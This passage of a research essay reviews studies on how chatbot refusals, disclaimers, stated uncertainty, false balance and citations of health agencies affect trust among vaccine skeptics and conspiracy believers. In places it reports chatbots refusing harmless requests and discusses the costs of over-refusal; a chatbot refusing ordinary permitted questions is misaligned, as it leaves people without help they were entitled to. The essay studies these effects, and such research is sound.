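Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the chat logs of 15 older models to look for an effect of refusals on what users do next, which ratings can't show. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

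Thirteen of the comparisons had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and was about 10 points for the version released in January 2024. Wording also seemed to matter. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered the likelihood of continuing by about 17 points and long ones by about 10.

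People who send risky prompts are more likely to leave whatever the chatbot does, so the comparison with near-identical prompts is important. With the model Koala-13b, users who met a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue than those who didn't, but only 3 points of that seemed to come from the refusal itself. The effect also varied between groups of users. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in a sample with riskier prompts. The drop among skeptics could be larger or smaller than both figures, and the logs don't identify them.

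It is hard to tell from users' reactions to a refusal whether they trust the chatbot. They may leave because they distrust it or because they accept that it won't help, and they may stay without trusting it. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. But most of these users were enthusiasts and testers, and their prompts had at least a slight sign of risky content.

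The most direct evidence on trust comes from the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. After the 18 questions, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including how trustworthy, believable and reliable it was, and whether they intended to use it in the future. The ratings did not differ detectably between the five groups. Participants strongly disliked the individual refusals but did not, on average, rate the system lower because of them.

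That is decent evidence that a few refusals don't ruin a chatbot's reputation with the general public. However, about half of the answers were false, which may have mattered so much to participants that the refusals made little difference. The researchers also averaged trust with friendliness, usefulness and other qualities into one score, which could have hidden a small loss of trust. And the study had about 120 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 points on the five-point scale.

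Although the average did not show it, participants with a high need for cognitive closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. Participants with an average or low need showed no clear difference. Need for cognitive closure is the desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. The researchers measured it before the experiment by asking how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" described each person.

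People with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure. So the users whom refusals put off most may also be a little easier to mislead if they look for an answer elsewhere.

A need for closure is different from distrust. Some skeptics want a definite answer, while others are comfortable with doubt but don't believe the CDC. Nahar and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of scientists or health agencies. If distrust of institutions affects how people react to a refusal, the experiment's averages could have hidden that effect too.

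## Why distrustful people may see a refusal as concealment

Parents who distrust doctors and technology companies may suspect a hidden motive when a chatbot refuses to answer, or treat the refusal as proof of a cover-up. They may also feel dismissed or resent being told what they can read. Parents who trust doctors and technology companies may instead attribute the refusal to caution or a glitch.

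Nobody appears to have tested experimentally whether people who distrust scientific institutions are more likely to see a chatbot's refusal as concealment. An experiment would have to measure people's trust in those institutions, randomly give them refusals or answers on a subject like the MMR vaccine, and ask why they thought the chatbot had replied that way. Nearly all the available evidence is by analogy with accusations of chatbot bias, the removal of social media posts, and interactions in doctors' offices.

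### Guessing at a hidden motive

Nahar and colleagues suggest that users may read an occasional refusal as caution and repeated refusals as incompetence. Neither reading assumes bad intent, so a user who concludes that the company is protecting vaccine makers is probably drawing on suspicions they already had.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how such suspicions affect a conversation. They recruited 2,144 US adults who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT over three exchanges. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful.

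Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and a quarter read that AI systems can be biased, with no direction specified. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The rest read that same message plus details of political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, next to a photo of him with a politician from that party.

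Among people who saw no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who read the longest message, it fell by 0.86 points, so the accusation cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. The version without Altman cut it by 23%. Of the people who saw no message, 34% gave up the belief completely, compared with 22% of those who read the longest one.

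General trust in AI chatbots fell much less, by a tenth of a standard deviation (d = -0.10). The longest message also led people to write and argue more, but it did not make them noticeably more dismissive. If a refusal raised a similar suspicion, most of the harm might come in the next few answers, because the reader would be more likely to argue with them.

The message about bias in no particular direction had no detectable effect. People apparently mind a chatbot biased against their own side far more than one biased in an unspecified direction. If this applies to refusals, "I can't give medical advice" should do less damage than a refusal that seems aimed at people who doubt vaccines.

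However, the experiment shows what happens once people suspect a chatbot, not whether a refusal would make them suspect it. The researchers raised the suspicion themselves through accusations, and ChatGPT then answered every participant. The suspicion was also about party politics, whereas a vaccine skeptic may be thinking of drug companies or the CDC. Participants did resemble skeptics in rejecting an expert consensus. Their prior trust in AI made no detectable difference to the results, but DiGiuseppe and Robison did not compare people by their trust in science.

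This kind of suspicion protects people from a misleading chatbot but gets in the way when a chatbot is correcting a mistake. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) treats it as a benefit. In those experiments, participants read a warning before a chatbot tried to change their views, and one group also learned about the chatbot's specific motives.

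People can also notice a chatbot's motive and still trust it. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy. These users were slightly more likely than a control group to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They trusted it about as much as other users did but were less willing to keep using it. Their suspicion rose only slightly, so stronger suspicion could still reduce trust.

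### Resisting a loss of freedom

Reactance is the urge to push back when someone seems to be taking away a freedom, and it often makes people want the forbidden thing more. A chatbot's refusal could provoke it because a company is deciding what an adult may read about their own child's health.

Some parents describe a similar feeling about doctors. *Parents' and Health Professionals' Attitudes to Advancing Primary MMR Vaccine Administration* reports that Danish parents who rejected the vaccine mistrusted the health care system and resisted being told what to do. One parent wanted "the entire system" to respect their free choice.

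*Novel Predictors of COVID-19 Protective Behaviors Among US Adults* found that people who are generally prone to reactance took fewer precautions against the virus, even after adjusting for factors like age, education and political party. They were also more likely to believe COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The overlap was only moderate, so many people presumably had one tendency without the other.

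Those findings are about rules that tell people what to do, while a refusal withholds something. *Triggering memories of lost freedom sparks anger and belief in bogus conspiracies* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two Canadian studies by Leonard and Philippe that are a little closer to a chatbot's refusal. In the first, 141 people read about Alex, who goes to buy flour during the pandemic without the required mask. Depending on the version, an employee sells Alex the flour, refuses and escorts Alex out, or refuses while screaming. Participants then described a personal memory that the story brought to mind.

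Among people who read either version with a refusal, those who recalled more frustration over lost autonomy endorsed more COVID-19 conspiracy theories a week later. There was no such link among people who read that Alex got the flour. Hedrih does not report that the refusal stories increased conspiracy belief on average. A refusal may therefore matter most to people it reminds of earlier refusals, such as a parent whose pediatrician once turned them away.

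In the second study, with 213 people, Leonard and Philippe flashed words from participants' own memories on a screen for 60 milliseconds, too briefly to read. Words from a memory of frustrated autonomy made people more likely to endorse an invented conspiracy theory. Subliminal priming results have often failed to replicate, so this one deserves less weight.

Researchers have also started to measure reactance to chatbots, though not to refusals. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) tested different styles of feedback from a chatbot that objects to a user's plans, such as eating a salty meal against dietary advice. A refusal might provoke less reactance than such a lecture, because a parent loses very little freedom when the same information is a few seconds' web search away. But if the chatbot also lectures the parent, both the refusal and the lecture could provoke reactance.

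### Feeling dismissed

When a chatbot explains a refusal, it often tells the parent to ask a doctor. Some of these parents have already asked one and felt that nobody listened.

*Childhood Vaccine Hesitancy as an Interaction‐Based Phenomenon* (Scavarda, Cardano and Gariglio, 2025) describes a father in Italy whom it calls Riccardo. He had found the ministry's material superficial, so when his son was three months old, he took his doubts about vaccines to a local health manager. Riccardo said the manager treated the meeting as a nuisance and told him that the handout contained everything he needed to know. He saw this as "medical chauvinism", and he and his wife decided not to vaccinate.

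About five years later, the boy needed his shots to start school. This time the doctors answered questions and explained what they were doing, and Riccardo came away with a less negative view of the health system.

A chatbot that sends someone like Riccardo back to an official web page is, in effect, giving him the handout again. But the manager also insulted him by saying that if all parents were like Riccardo, he would go back to vaccinating people in Africa. We can't use Riccardo's story to separate the effect of the insult from that of the missing answer, and it is one man's recollection of a meeting years earlier.

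A poor explanation can also damage trust. Nurmi and Harman (2021), in *Why do parents refuse childhood vaccination?*, interviewed 38 Finnish parents who had refused some or all vaccines. One mother, Mia, said that her son stopped talking soon after a vaccination. Clinic staff said that learning to walk had caused it, but he had lost his words before he could walk. Then they blamed the birth of his sister, but she was born more than six months after he started walking. Mia stopped vaccinating. She may well have been wrong about the vaccine, but she had good reason to reject both explanations. A chatbot that gives an implausible reason for refusing could lose a skeptic's trust in the same way.

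Other research suggests these cases are not unusual. *Parental doubts regarding childhood vaccinations after the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that Polish parents looked elsewhere when health workers knew too little to address their concerns. *Exploration of Vaccination Attitudes Among Parents and Caregivers* cites reviews that link dismissive treatment of parents' concerns with lower vaccination. Some of that link could run the other way, since parents who have already decided against vaccines may have shorter, tenser conversations with doctors and remember them as dismissive.

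The closest medical analogy to a refusal is a pediatrician who turns away families that won't vaccinate. About half of US pediatric practices turn away children whose parents decline the MMR vaccine, according to Medscape's *Unvaccinated Children in Pediatric Care* (2025), and it is still uncertain whether this gets more of those children vaccinated. Sean O'Leary, who has studied these policies, told Medical Xpress (2020) that researchers also needed to find out what message the policies send to parents. This question matters most for chatbots, but O'Leary did not have an answer to it.

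*Parents' Experiences Discussing Pediatric Vaccination with Healthcare Providers* reports a small survey of 95 parents at Canadian naturopathic clinics. About 26% were less comfortable continuing with their physician after discussing vaccination, and 28% said the discussion had influenced them to seek naturopathic care. But everyone in the survey was already using naturopathic care, so these figures probably overstate how often such conversations drive parents away. Only 5% (about five parents) had heard from their physician that refusing vaccines would mean losing care, too few to show how the threat affected their trust.

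The analogy probably exaggerates the harm from a chatbot's refusal. A family that loses its pediatrician loses medical care and perhaps a relationship of several years, while a parent who gets a refusal can ask another chatbot.

### Treating silence as proof

Taking a refusal as evidence of a cover-up isn't always irrational. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody is hiding a link between MMR and autism. The parent expects a chatbot to refuse the question 50% of the time if there is a cover-up and 5% of the time if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, a refusal should raise their estimate to 71%:

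(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.71

A direct answer should lower it to about 12%.

The weak point in the parent's reasoning is the gap between 50% and 5%. Chatbots also refuse harmless requests on subjects nobody has a reason to hide, sometimes because of a text's length. If the parent knew this and expected refusals to be about equally common with or without a cover-up, a refusal would barely change their estimate.

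A self-sealing belief is one that no evidence can count against. Hedrih (2025), in *Conspiracy beliefs are higher in societies with lower freedom of speech*, points out that people who hold conspiracy beliefs tend to interpret counterarguments as part of the conspiracy. They might take a refusal as proof of a cover-up and a direct answer as propaganda. These two readings are inconsistent, because if a refusal makes a cover-up more likely, a direct answer must make it less likely.

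If someone's belief is self-sealing, a refusal does little harm, since a direct answer would not have changed their mind either. A refusal harms the parent in the example more, because a direct answer would have reassured them. There are probably far more people like that parent, given that KFF classed only about 1% of adults as committed believers in vaccine myths.

Refusing to discuss a claim could also make it more attractive. PsyPost's *Buying into conspiracy theories can be exciting* describes political scientist Michael Barkun's idea of "stigmatized knowledge", which is that conspiracy theorists love sources that are obscure or that other people look down on.

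*Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) summarizes three studies in which Parker and colleagues tested how people react to claims of censorship. In one study, 390 people imagined that someone had censored information about COVID-19's laboratory origins, alternative treatments or vaccine risks. Liberals generally assumed that the information was false or harmful, while conservatives tended to assume that powerful people were suppressing something valuable.

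But claims of censorship did not make headlines more believable to conservatives. In another study, 1,000 people read headlines on the same three topics. Some headlines were neutral, and others claimed that someone was hiding the truth. Conservatives found both kinds about equally attractive and believable, while liberals believed the headlines that claimed concealment less.

In the third, more worrying study, Parker and colleagues showed 973 people a headline about vaccine risks and then an article with made-up data. Readers had to calculate proportions to see that vaccination did not increase the risk of severe symptoms. Conservatives were more likely to get this wrong if the headline had presented the information as censored. If chatbot refusals have a similar effect, a skeptic who has just received one might misread the next piece of evidence, even if it is good.

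These studies sorted people by ideology, which is only a rough stand-in for distrust. Participants also saw headlines that claimed censorship, but no one refused them anything. Because the topics all appealed to conservatives, the results don't show whether liberals would react the same way to censorship of claims they like.

Bertin, Tognon and colleagues (2026) manipulated censorship more broadly. In three of their four experiments, people who read that a country had little freedom of speech endorsed more conspiracy beliefs. In two of those three, participants read about a fictional country where an opposition leader had died in a car crash, and they were more likely to suspect the government if they had learned that the country persecuted journalists. Hedrih notes that this may simply be a sensible judgment about such a government. A comparison of 68 real countries was less convincing,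 because the link disappeared after controlling for corruption and electoral democracy.

In the last experiment, low freedom of speech increased conspiracy beliefs, but high freedom did not reduce them below the control group's level. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, answering questions openly would prevent a loss of trust but would not increase it.

### Removed posts and the laboratory-origin reversal

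In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, citing ongoing investigations into the origin of the virus. Nobody had proved the claim by then, but more scientists and officials were publicly saying that a laboratory accident deserved investigation. The ban did not strictly cover the theory that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory, but this distinction was easy to miss.

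Facebook mistakenly treated an open question as settled, which is the reverse of false balance. People who already suspected a cover-up saw it ban a claim and then allow it less than four months later, though the claim had been neither proved nor disproved. Chatbots run the same risk if they refuse to discuss open questions. The risk is much lower for MMR and autism, where a reversal is very unlikely.

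No published study seems to have measured trust in Facebook or health agencies just before and after the reversal, so its effect on trust is unknown. *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* argues that silencing opposing views can breed mistrust and that the public prefers full transparency when risks are uncertain, but it presents one side of the case.

An effect might have been hard to detect anyway, because suspicion among Republicans could not have risen much. In Pew Research Center surveys between 2020 and 2024, about nine in ten Republicans said that social media sites probably censor political views, as did a smaller majority of Democrats.

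A Finnish case gives some idea of how a reversal can affect trust. In 2009 and 2010, half of Finland's population received Pandemrix, an H1N1 influenza vaccine that health officials had described as safe. Researchers later recognized that it increased the risk of narcolepsy. Several of the parents whom Nurmi and Harman interviewed between 2016 and 2019 called this the "wake-up call" that first made them question vaccination. Others already avoided vaccines and took it as proof that they were right. Fewer people got influenza vaccines in the following years. Pandemrix injured children, so it presumably affected trust much more than a change in Facebook's rules did, but both cases gave skeptics a real example of confident authorities having to back down.

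Warning labels seem less risky than removal. They leave a post up and add a caution, so they are more like a hedged answer than a refusal. Cameron Martel and David Rand reported in 2024 that fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false headlines even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, though by less than among other people.

### Why the effect may be small

Many skeptics may never get a refusal themselves. If chatbots refuse about 1% of ordinary vaccine questions, someone who asks ten has roughly a 10% chance of getting at least one refusal. But skeptics can also see other people's refusals in screenshots, which are easy to share and more interesting than screenshots of ordinary answers.

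Some people may also distrust the system whatever a chatbot does. *On the relationship between conspiracy theory beliefs, misinformation, and vaccine hesitancy* raises the possibility that COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs are only a symptom of a deeper problem, or that people adopt them to justify decisions they have already made. In that case, censoring or correcting the beliefs would do little to change vaccination rates, and whether a chatbot refused or answered well would also make little difference.

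Finally, skeptics may see a machine as more neutral than an institution. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) studied a chatbot that helped voters compare political parties. Most users found it balanced. About 10% thought it portrayed some parties somewhat more positively, and fewer than 2% thought it strongly favored some. Most interviewees trusted it to some degree, including those with a negative attitude toward AI. But the chatbot was designed to answer political questions, so the study doesn't show whether users would still have considered it neutral if it had refused.

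That reputation may not last. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group did not yet have strong opinions about the political bias of chatbots, but President Trump and Elon Musk have both accused AI models of being "woke". A skeptic who has heard those accusations already has political bias as an explanation when a chatbot refuses to answer.

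## Disclaimers, stated uncertainty and presenting both sides

A chatbot can hedge in at least four ways, which seem to affect trust differently. It can add a disclaimer about itself ("I can make mistakes"), state real uncertainty about the evidence ("researchers don't fully know what causes autism"), stay vague to avoid controversy ("vaccines are a complex and personal issue"), or set out opposing views, with or without saying which one the evidence supports.

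There is little direct evidence on skeptics here too. Two small experiments measured how people with conspiracy beliefs react to a chatbot, and one survey asked vaccine-hesitant people about official communication. The remaining evidence comes from general samples, where many participants read news articles or statistics instead of chatbot answers.

### Disclaimers about the chatbot

ChatGPT shows all its users the same warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a more pointed warning. In October 2023 they asked 508 German adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles. Everyone read the same accurate conversation with an invented chatbot, ChatAI. One group also read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its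 information might suffer.

The warning had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found ChatAI or how credible they found its answer. Its effect on perceived trustworthiness was 0.07 (Cohen's f, where 0.1 is small and 0.4 is large). People's existing attitude toward chatbots (0.55) and their attitude toward nanoparticles in sunscreen (0.28) had much larger effects.

Many participants may have skimmed past the warning, since 55% failed a check on whether they remembered it. But excluding those who failed left the result much the same.

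A general disclaimer therefore probably does little harm or good. This may not hold for vaccines, because the researchers deliberately chose a subject that few Germans have strong feelings about. Medical disclaimers from chatbots, such as "I am not a doctor, so please ask one," also differ from a warning about data quality because they refer skeptics to someone they may already distrust.

In February 2024, Greussing and colleagues gave the same sunscreen information to 1,059 new participants, telling some that it came from a chatbot called ChatAI and others that it came from a scientist. Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 out of seven against 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). The researchers had expected people to trust the chatbot more, reasoning that machines seem free of personal interests.

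Participants thought the scientist was more objective than the chatbot, and this difference statistically accounted for more than half of the gap in trustworthiness. So the average German adult does not seem to regard a chatbot as a neutral alternative to a biased expert. A person who thinks scientists work for drug companies might well rank the two the other way around, but the published comparison doesn't report results for such people separately.

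### Honest uncertainty about the evidence

Scientists and journalists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a figure for UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw the figure alone. Others also saw a range, which for unemployment ran from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

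The two ways of admitting uncertainty had quite different effects on trust in the pooled results of the four experiments. The table shows each effect in standard deviations, compared with expressing no uncertainty.

| How the text stated uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a range | -0.15 | -0.03 |
| In words only | -0.55 | -0.21 |

Giving a numerical range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that the range's precision makes admitting uncertainty look less like incompetence. A reader who learns only that a number is uncertain has to guess how wrong it might be.

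These results held up fairly well on contested subjects. People reacted to uncertainty about global temperature much as they did to uncertainty about tigers. In the fourth experiment, which used UK migration figures, people with negative attitudes toward immigration trusted the number and the civil servants behind it less from the start, but stating the uncertainty did not affect them noticeably differently from other people. This is a useful but limited analogy for skeptics, because the researchers divided the sample at its midpoint, so the "negative" half included many people with mild views.

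In a field test on the BBC News website, putting a range around the headline figure in a real article on unemployment also did not detectably lower trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist among 1,531 readers. These readers already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of seven, so they were not a particularly skeptical audience.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% made the number seem at most slightly less trustworthy and did not change how participants saw its source. Saying only that there was "some uncertainty" could reduce trust in both. In a second study,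 of 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range to forecasts also did little harm to trust.

The evidence that prior beliefs don't matter is less settled. Dries and colleagues (2025), cited in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), concluded that how stating uncertainty affects trust depends on whether the evidence is consistent with what people already believe. If so, a skeptic might react differently to "we aren't sure this vaccine works" and "we aren't sure this vaccine is harmful", even though both express uncertainty.

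Chatbots also hedge about things other than numbers, such as the limits of a study. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, this usually does no harm. In one experiment, students who read news stories about cancer research found scientists more trustworthy when the scientists admitted the limits of their work. A repeat with shoppers found no increase in trust in the scientists, though the journalists seemed more credible. Qualifying words like "may" rarely matter. Casual ones like "sort of" made a communicator look worse, but only to people with weaker scientific reasoning.

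Reporting that experts disagree is riskier. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research in which people read either that experts were split over a link between aluminum and Alzheimer's disease or that all of them agreed the question was uncertain. According to the review, the split tended to lower the source's credibility. "Researchers agree that they don't yet know" may therefore be safer than "researchers disagree", provided it is true.

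Admitting uncertainty early can also limit the loss of trust if the evidence changes. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, ran a randomized trial on announcements about COVID-19 vaccines. Trust in an official generally fell when a vaccine turned out to work less well than announced, but it fell less among people who had first heard an uncertain estimate. This matters mainly for open questions, such as where COVID-19 came from.

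### Openness about drawbacks, and vagueness

A chatbot that is honest about a vaccine's drawbacks may gain trust and still persuade fewer people to get vaccinated. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, found that openness about negative features made people less willing to take a vaccine but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and left people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, about half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

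The result suggests that vagueness has few advantages even for someone who cares only about vaccination rates. Trust and behavior also moved in opposite directions, which shows that trust is a poor stand-in for behavior. However, the participants read information from health authorities about new vaccines, whereas MMR has decades of data behind it, and most of the side effects a chatbot would have to disclose are mild, such as a fever.

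Some vaccine-hesitant people say that missing information made them more skeptical. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing, including about harms and uncertainties.

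That means about 21% of the whole sample became more skeptical and complained of missing information. This is direct evidence about skeptics, but it relies on their own explanation of why their views changed. People who had already turned against vaccines may have found "they didn't tell us everything" an easy reason to give afterward. The survey also didn't cover chatbots.

Still, it fits what the Petersen experiments found using random assignment, and it makes some evasions look worse than others. ChatGPT's reply to Ross, for example, left out the list of papers, which is the kind of information these people said they had missed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both discourage such omissions.

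### Giving skeptics both sides

Conspiracy believers seem to like a chatbot that gives both sides. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, built a chatbot called Infobot that offered US adults eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected the mainstream view and four opposed it, including two that referred to a secret agenda or plot. Participants had to read at least four summaries before rating the chatbot.

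The first study compared 84 people who scored high on a general measure of conspiracy belief with 93 who scored low. The high scorers trusted Infobot more (5.48 versus 4.39 on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They were also much more eager to use such a chatbot again (5.86 versus 4.05).

These believers were no more doubtful about human-caused climate change than the other group, so the study did not really test climate skeptics. A second study did, with 23 people who believed conspiracy theories about climate change and 35 who did not. The believers again trusted the chatbot more (5.54 versus 4.54).

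The gap of about one point is large, and it appeared in both studies. But both samples were small, partly because the researchers dropped people who barely used the chatbot and kept only those with strong or weak conspiracy beliefs. They analyzed 177 of 311 recruits in the first study and 58 of 176 in the second.

A bigger problem is that Dubey and colleagues did not include a chatbot that gave only the mainstream view. The believers may simply like chatbots more, whatever the content. KFF found that people who use AI weekly for health information are more likely to believe vaccine myths, which would fit that explanation. In the first study the believers were also much younger, which could have made them more comfortable with the technology. Age is a less likely explanation in the second study, where the groups were closer in age but the gap was about the same. The instructions also told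 everyone that news chatbots present a balanced selection, which may have primed people to see Infobot as fair.

Although the believers trusted the chatbot, in the first study they spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles. They averaged 13 seconds on one of these, compared with 30 seconds for the other group. They also spent less time on one of the opposing articles, so the difference may partly reflect faster reading. The researchers did not measure beliefs about climate change both before and after participants used Infobot, so we don't know whether it changed anyone's mind.

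Infobot also achieved its balance by giving a well-supported view and a conspiracy theory four headlines each. Even if this wins trust, it would not show whether skeptics would still trust a chatbot that answers questions after it said which side the evidence supports.

### Perceived slant and instructions to be neutral

The largest study of how readers judge chatbot answers is about politics. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and had Americans compare the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views.

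*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises unbiased output. A company's reputation for neutrality, or its owner's politics, therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will find its answers neutral. These models are now old, so the ranking may have changed.

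The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. Readers, particularly Republicans, saw less slant in the new answers. Readers also said they were more likely to trust these answers and to consider using the model. The neutral answers contained more words like "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". One, about the death penalty, acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments for and against.

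Presenting both sides is probably an improvement on a question like the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still weigh justice, mercy and the risk of error differently. On a factual question, the same approach could make readers think the evidence is more divided than it is. "Vaccines and autism is a complex topic with strong views on both sides" would be a bad answer, even though it might well score as neutral.

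Harrison quotes Hall as saying that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. Hall also suspects that readers may see a chatbot as biased if it says it will just give the facts. If that is right, a correct answer about MMR could reduce trust somewhat however well the chatbot words it. The experiment can't settle this, because its topics were mostly about values and it grouped people by party instead of by their trust in science.

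In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested chatbots without asking readers for ratings. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that in this test ChatGPT frequently gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini overwhelmingly offered both sides. The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second argument, so its results probably exaggerate how one-sided normal answers are.

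Its measure would also work poorly for settled science. A chatbot that says only that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism has presented one side, so it would look biased by a count of sides, while a chatbot that added an unsupported claim of harm would look fair. A company that tuned its models to do well on such tests could produce more false balance, particularly now that vaccines are a partisan subject.

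### Where fair balance becomes false balance

The table gives three invented answers to a vaccine question and a climate question. Each answer conveys a position on the state of the evidence, including the one that seems neutral.

| Version | "Do vaccines cause autism?" | "Are humans causing climate change?" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | "No. The science is settled." | "Yes. The science is settled." |
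| Weighed | "Many studies have looked for a link with MMR and found none. Researchers have studied some other infant vaccines less thoroughly one by one, but the specific suspicions they have tested have not held up. They still don't fully know what causes autism." | "Yes, mainly by burning fossil fuels. The climate has also changed naturally in the past, as skeptics point out, but natural causes can't explain the recent warming. How much warmer it will get is less certain." |
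| Equal | "Experts disagree. Some health bodies say there is no link, while some researchers and parents say there is. Both sides make important points." | "Scientists still debate this. Many blame fossil fuels, while others point to the sun and natural cycles. Both views deserve consideration." |

The flat vaccine answer is right about MMR but omits the gap in research on other vaccines, and a skeptic who has read the CDC's rewritten page could feel that the chatbot had hidden that gap. The flat climate answer omits less because the question is only about the cause of warming. It would mislead a user who took "settled" to cover forecasts of how much the planet will warm.

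Flat answers such as "The science is settled" may also annoy skeptics because the only support they offer is expert agreement. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study by Aklin and Urpelainen in which greater agreement among experts increased support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who distrusted them. The distrustful group may have taken the agreement as a sign of collusion.

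The weighed answers are the most accurate. They are balanced in that they mention the opposing argument, but they also assess how well it holds up. Their main drawback is length, and they may also introduce a doubt that some users didn't have. For example, a parent who had only wondered about MMR now knows that researchers have studied other vaccines less. But the parent asked about vaccines in general, and leaving this out would be worse if they found out later.

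The equal answers are false balance, even though parts of them are true. Health bodies have disagreed about what to say on vaccines and autism since the CDC rewrote its page, and some parents do report a link. But a disagreement between institutions doesn't mean that the studies are evenly divided. Someone who took the equal vaccine answer at face value might put the chance of a link at about 50%. Only about a quarter of adults in KFF's poll leaned toward the MMR claim, so believing this answer would move most people further from the evidence.

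The climate version is worse because it falsely implies that scientists disagree about whether humans are the main cause of climate change. Readers who believe this may also think less of climate scientists, just as people thought less of experts after reading that they were split over aluminum and Alzheimer's disease. An answer meant to seem fair to skeptics could then lower everyone else's trust in researchers.

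The equal format does suit related policy questions, such as "Should schools require the MMR vaccine?" and "Should the government tax carbon emissions?", as long as the chatbot still corrects false claims. Telling the chatbot to sound neutral on every question would probably make its answers to these two fairer but its answers to the two in the table less accurate.

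## Citing health agencies and mainstream sources to people who distrust them

When a chatbot supports an answer with "according to the CDC" or a link to a newspaper, that support depends on the reader trusting the source. A skeptic may see the same citation as a reason to discount the answer.

Most of the evidence here is indirect. Two surveys of general samples compared trust in chatbots with trust in other sources, and a third asked people about a chatbot that carried the WHO's name. The experiments on sources that skeptics do trust used statements by politicians, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy.

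### Why chatbots rely on mainstream sources

Chatbots rely on health agencies and mainstream sources partly because of their training. The text they learn from includes decades of journal articles, medical websites and news reports reporting no link between vaccines and autism, along with plenty of material claiming one. Companies then train the models further on graded answers, and graders probably check medical answers against medical authorities.

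Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. They turn the question into a query, read some of the top results and write a reply with links. Search engines tend to rank well-known, widely linked sites highly, so health agencies, hospitals and large news outlets often come first. Company rules also favor these sources, most clearly Google's ban on medical information that conflicts with the consensus.

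A chatbot might now describe the CDC's view on vaccines and autism differently depending on whether it searches the web. Its training data ends at a fixed date, and for most of the past 25 years the CDC's position was that vaccines do not cause autism. A search today may instead return the page that the CDC rewrote in November 2025.

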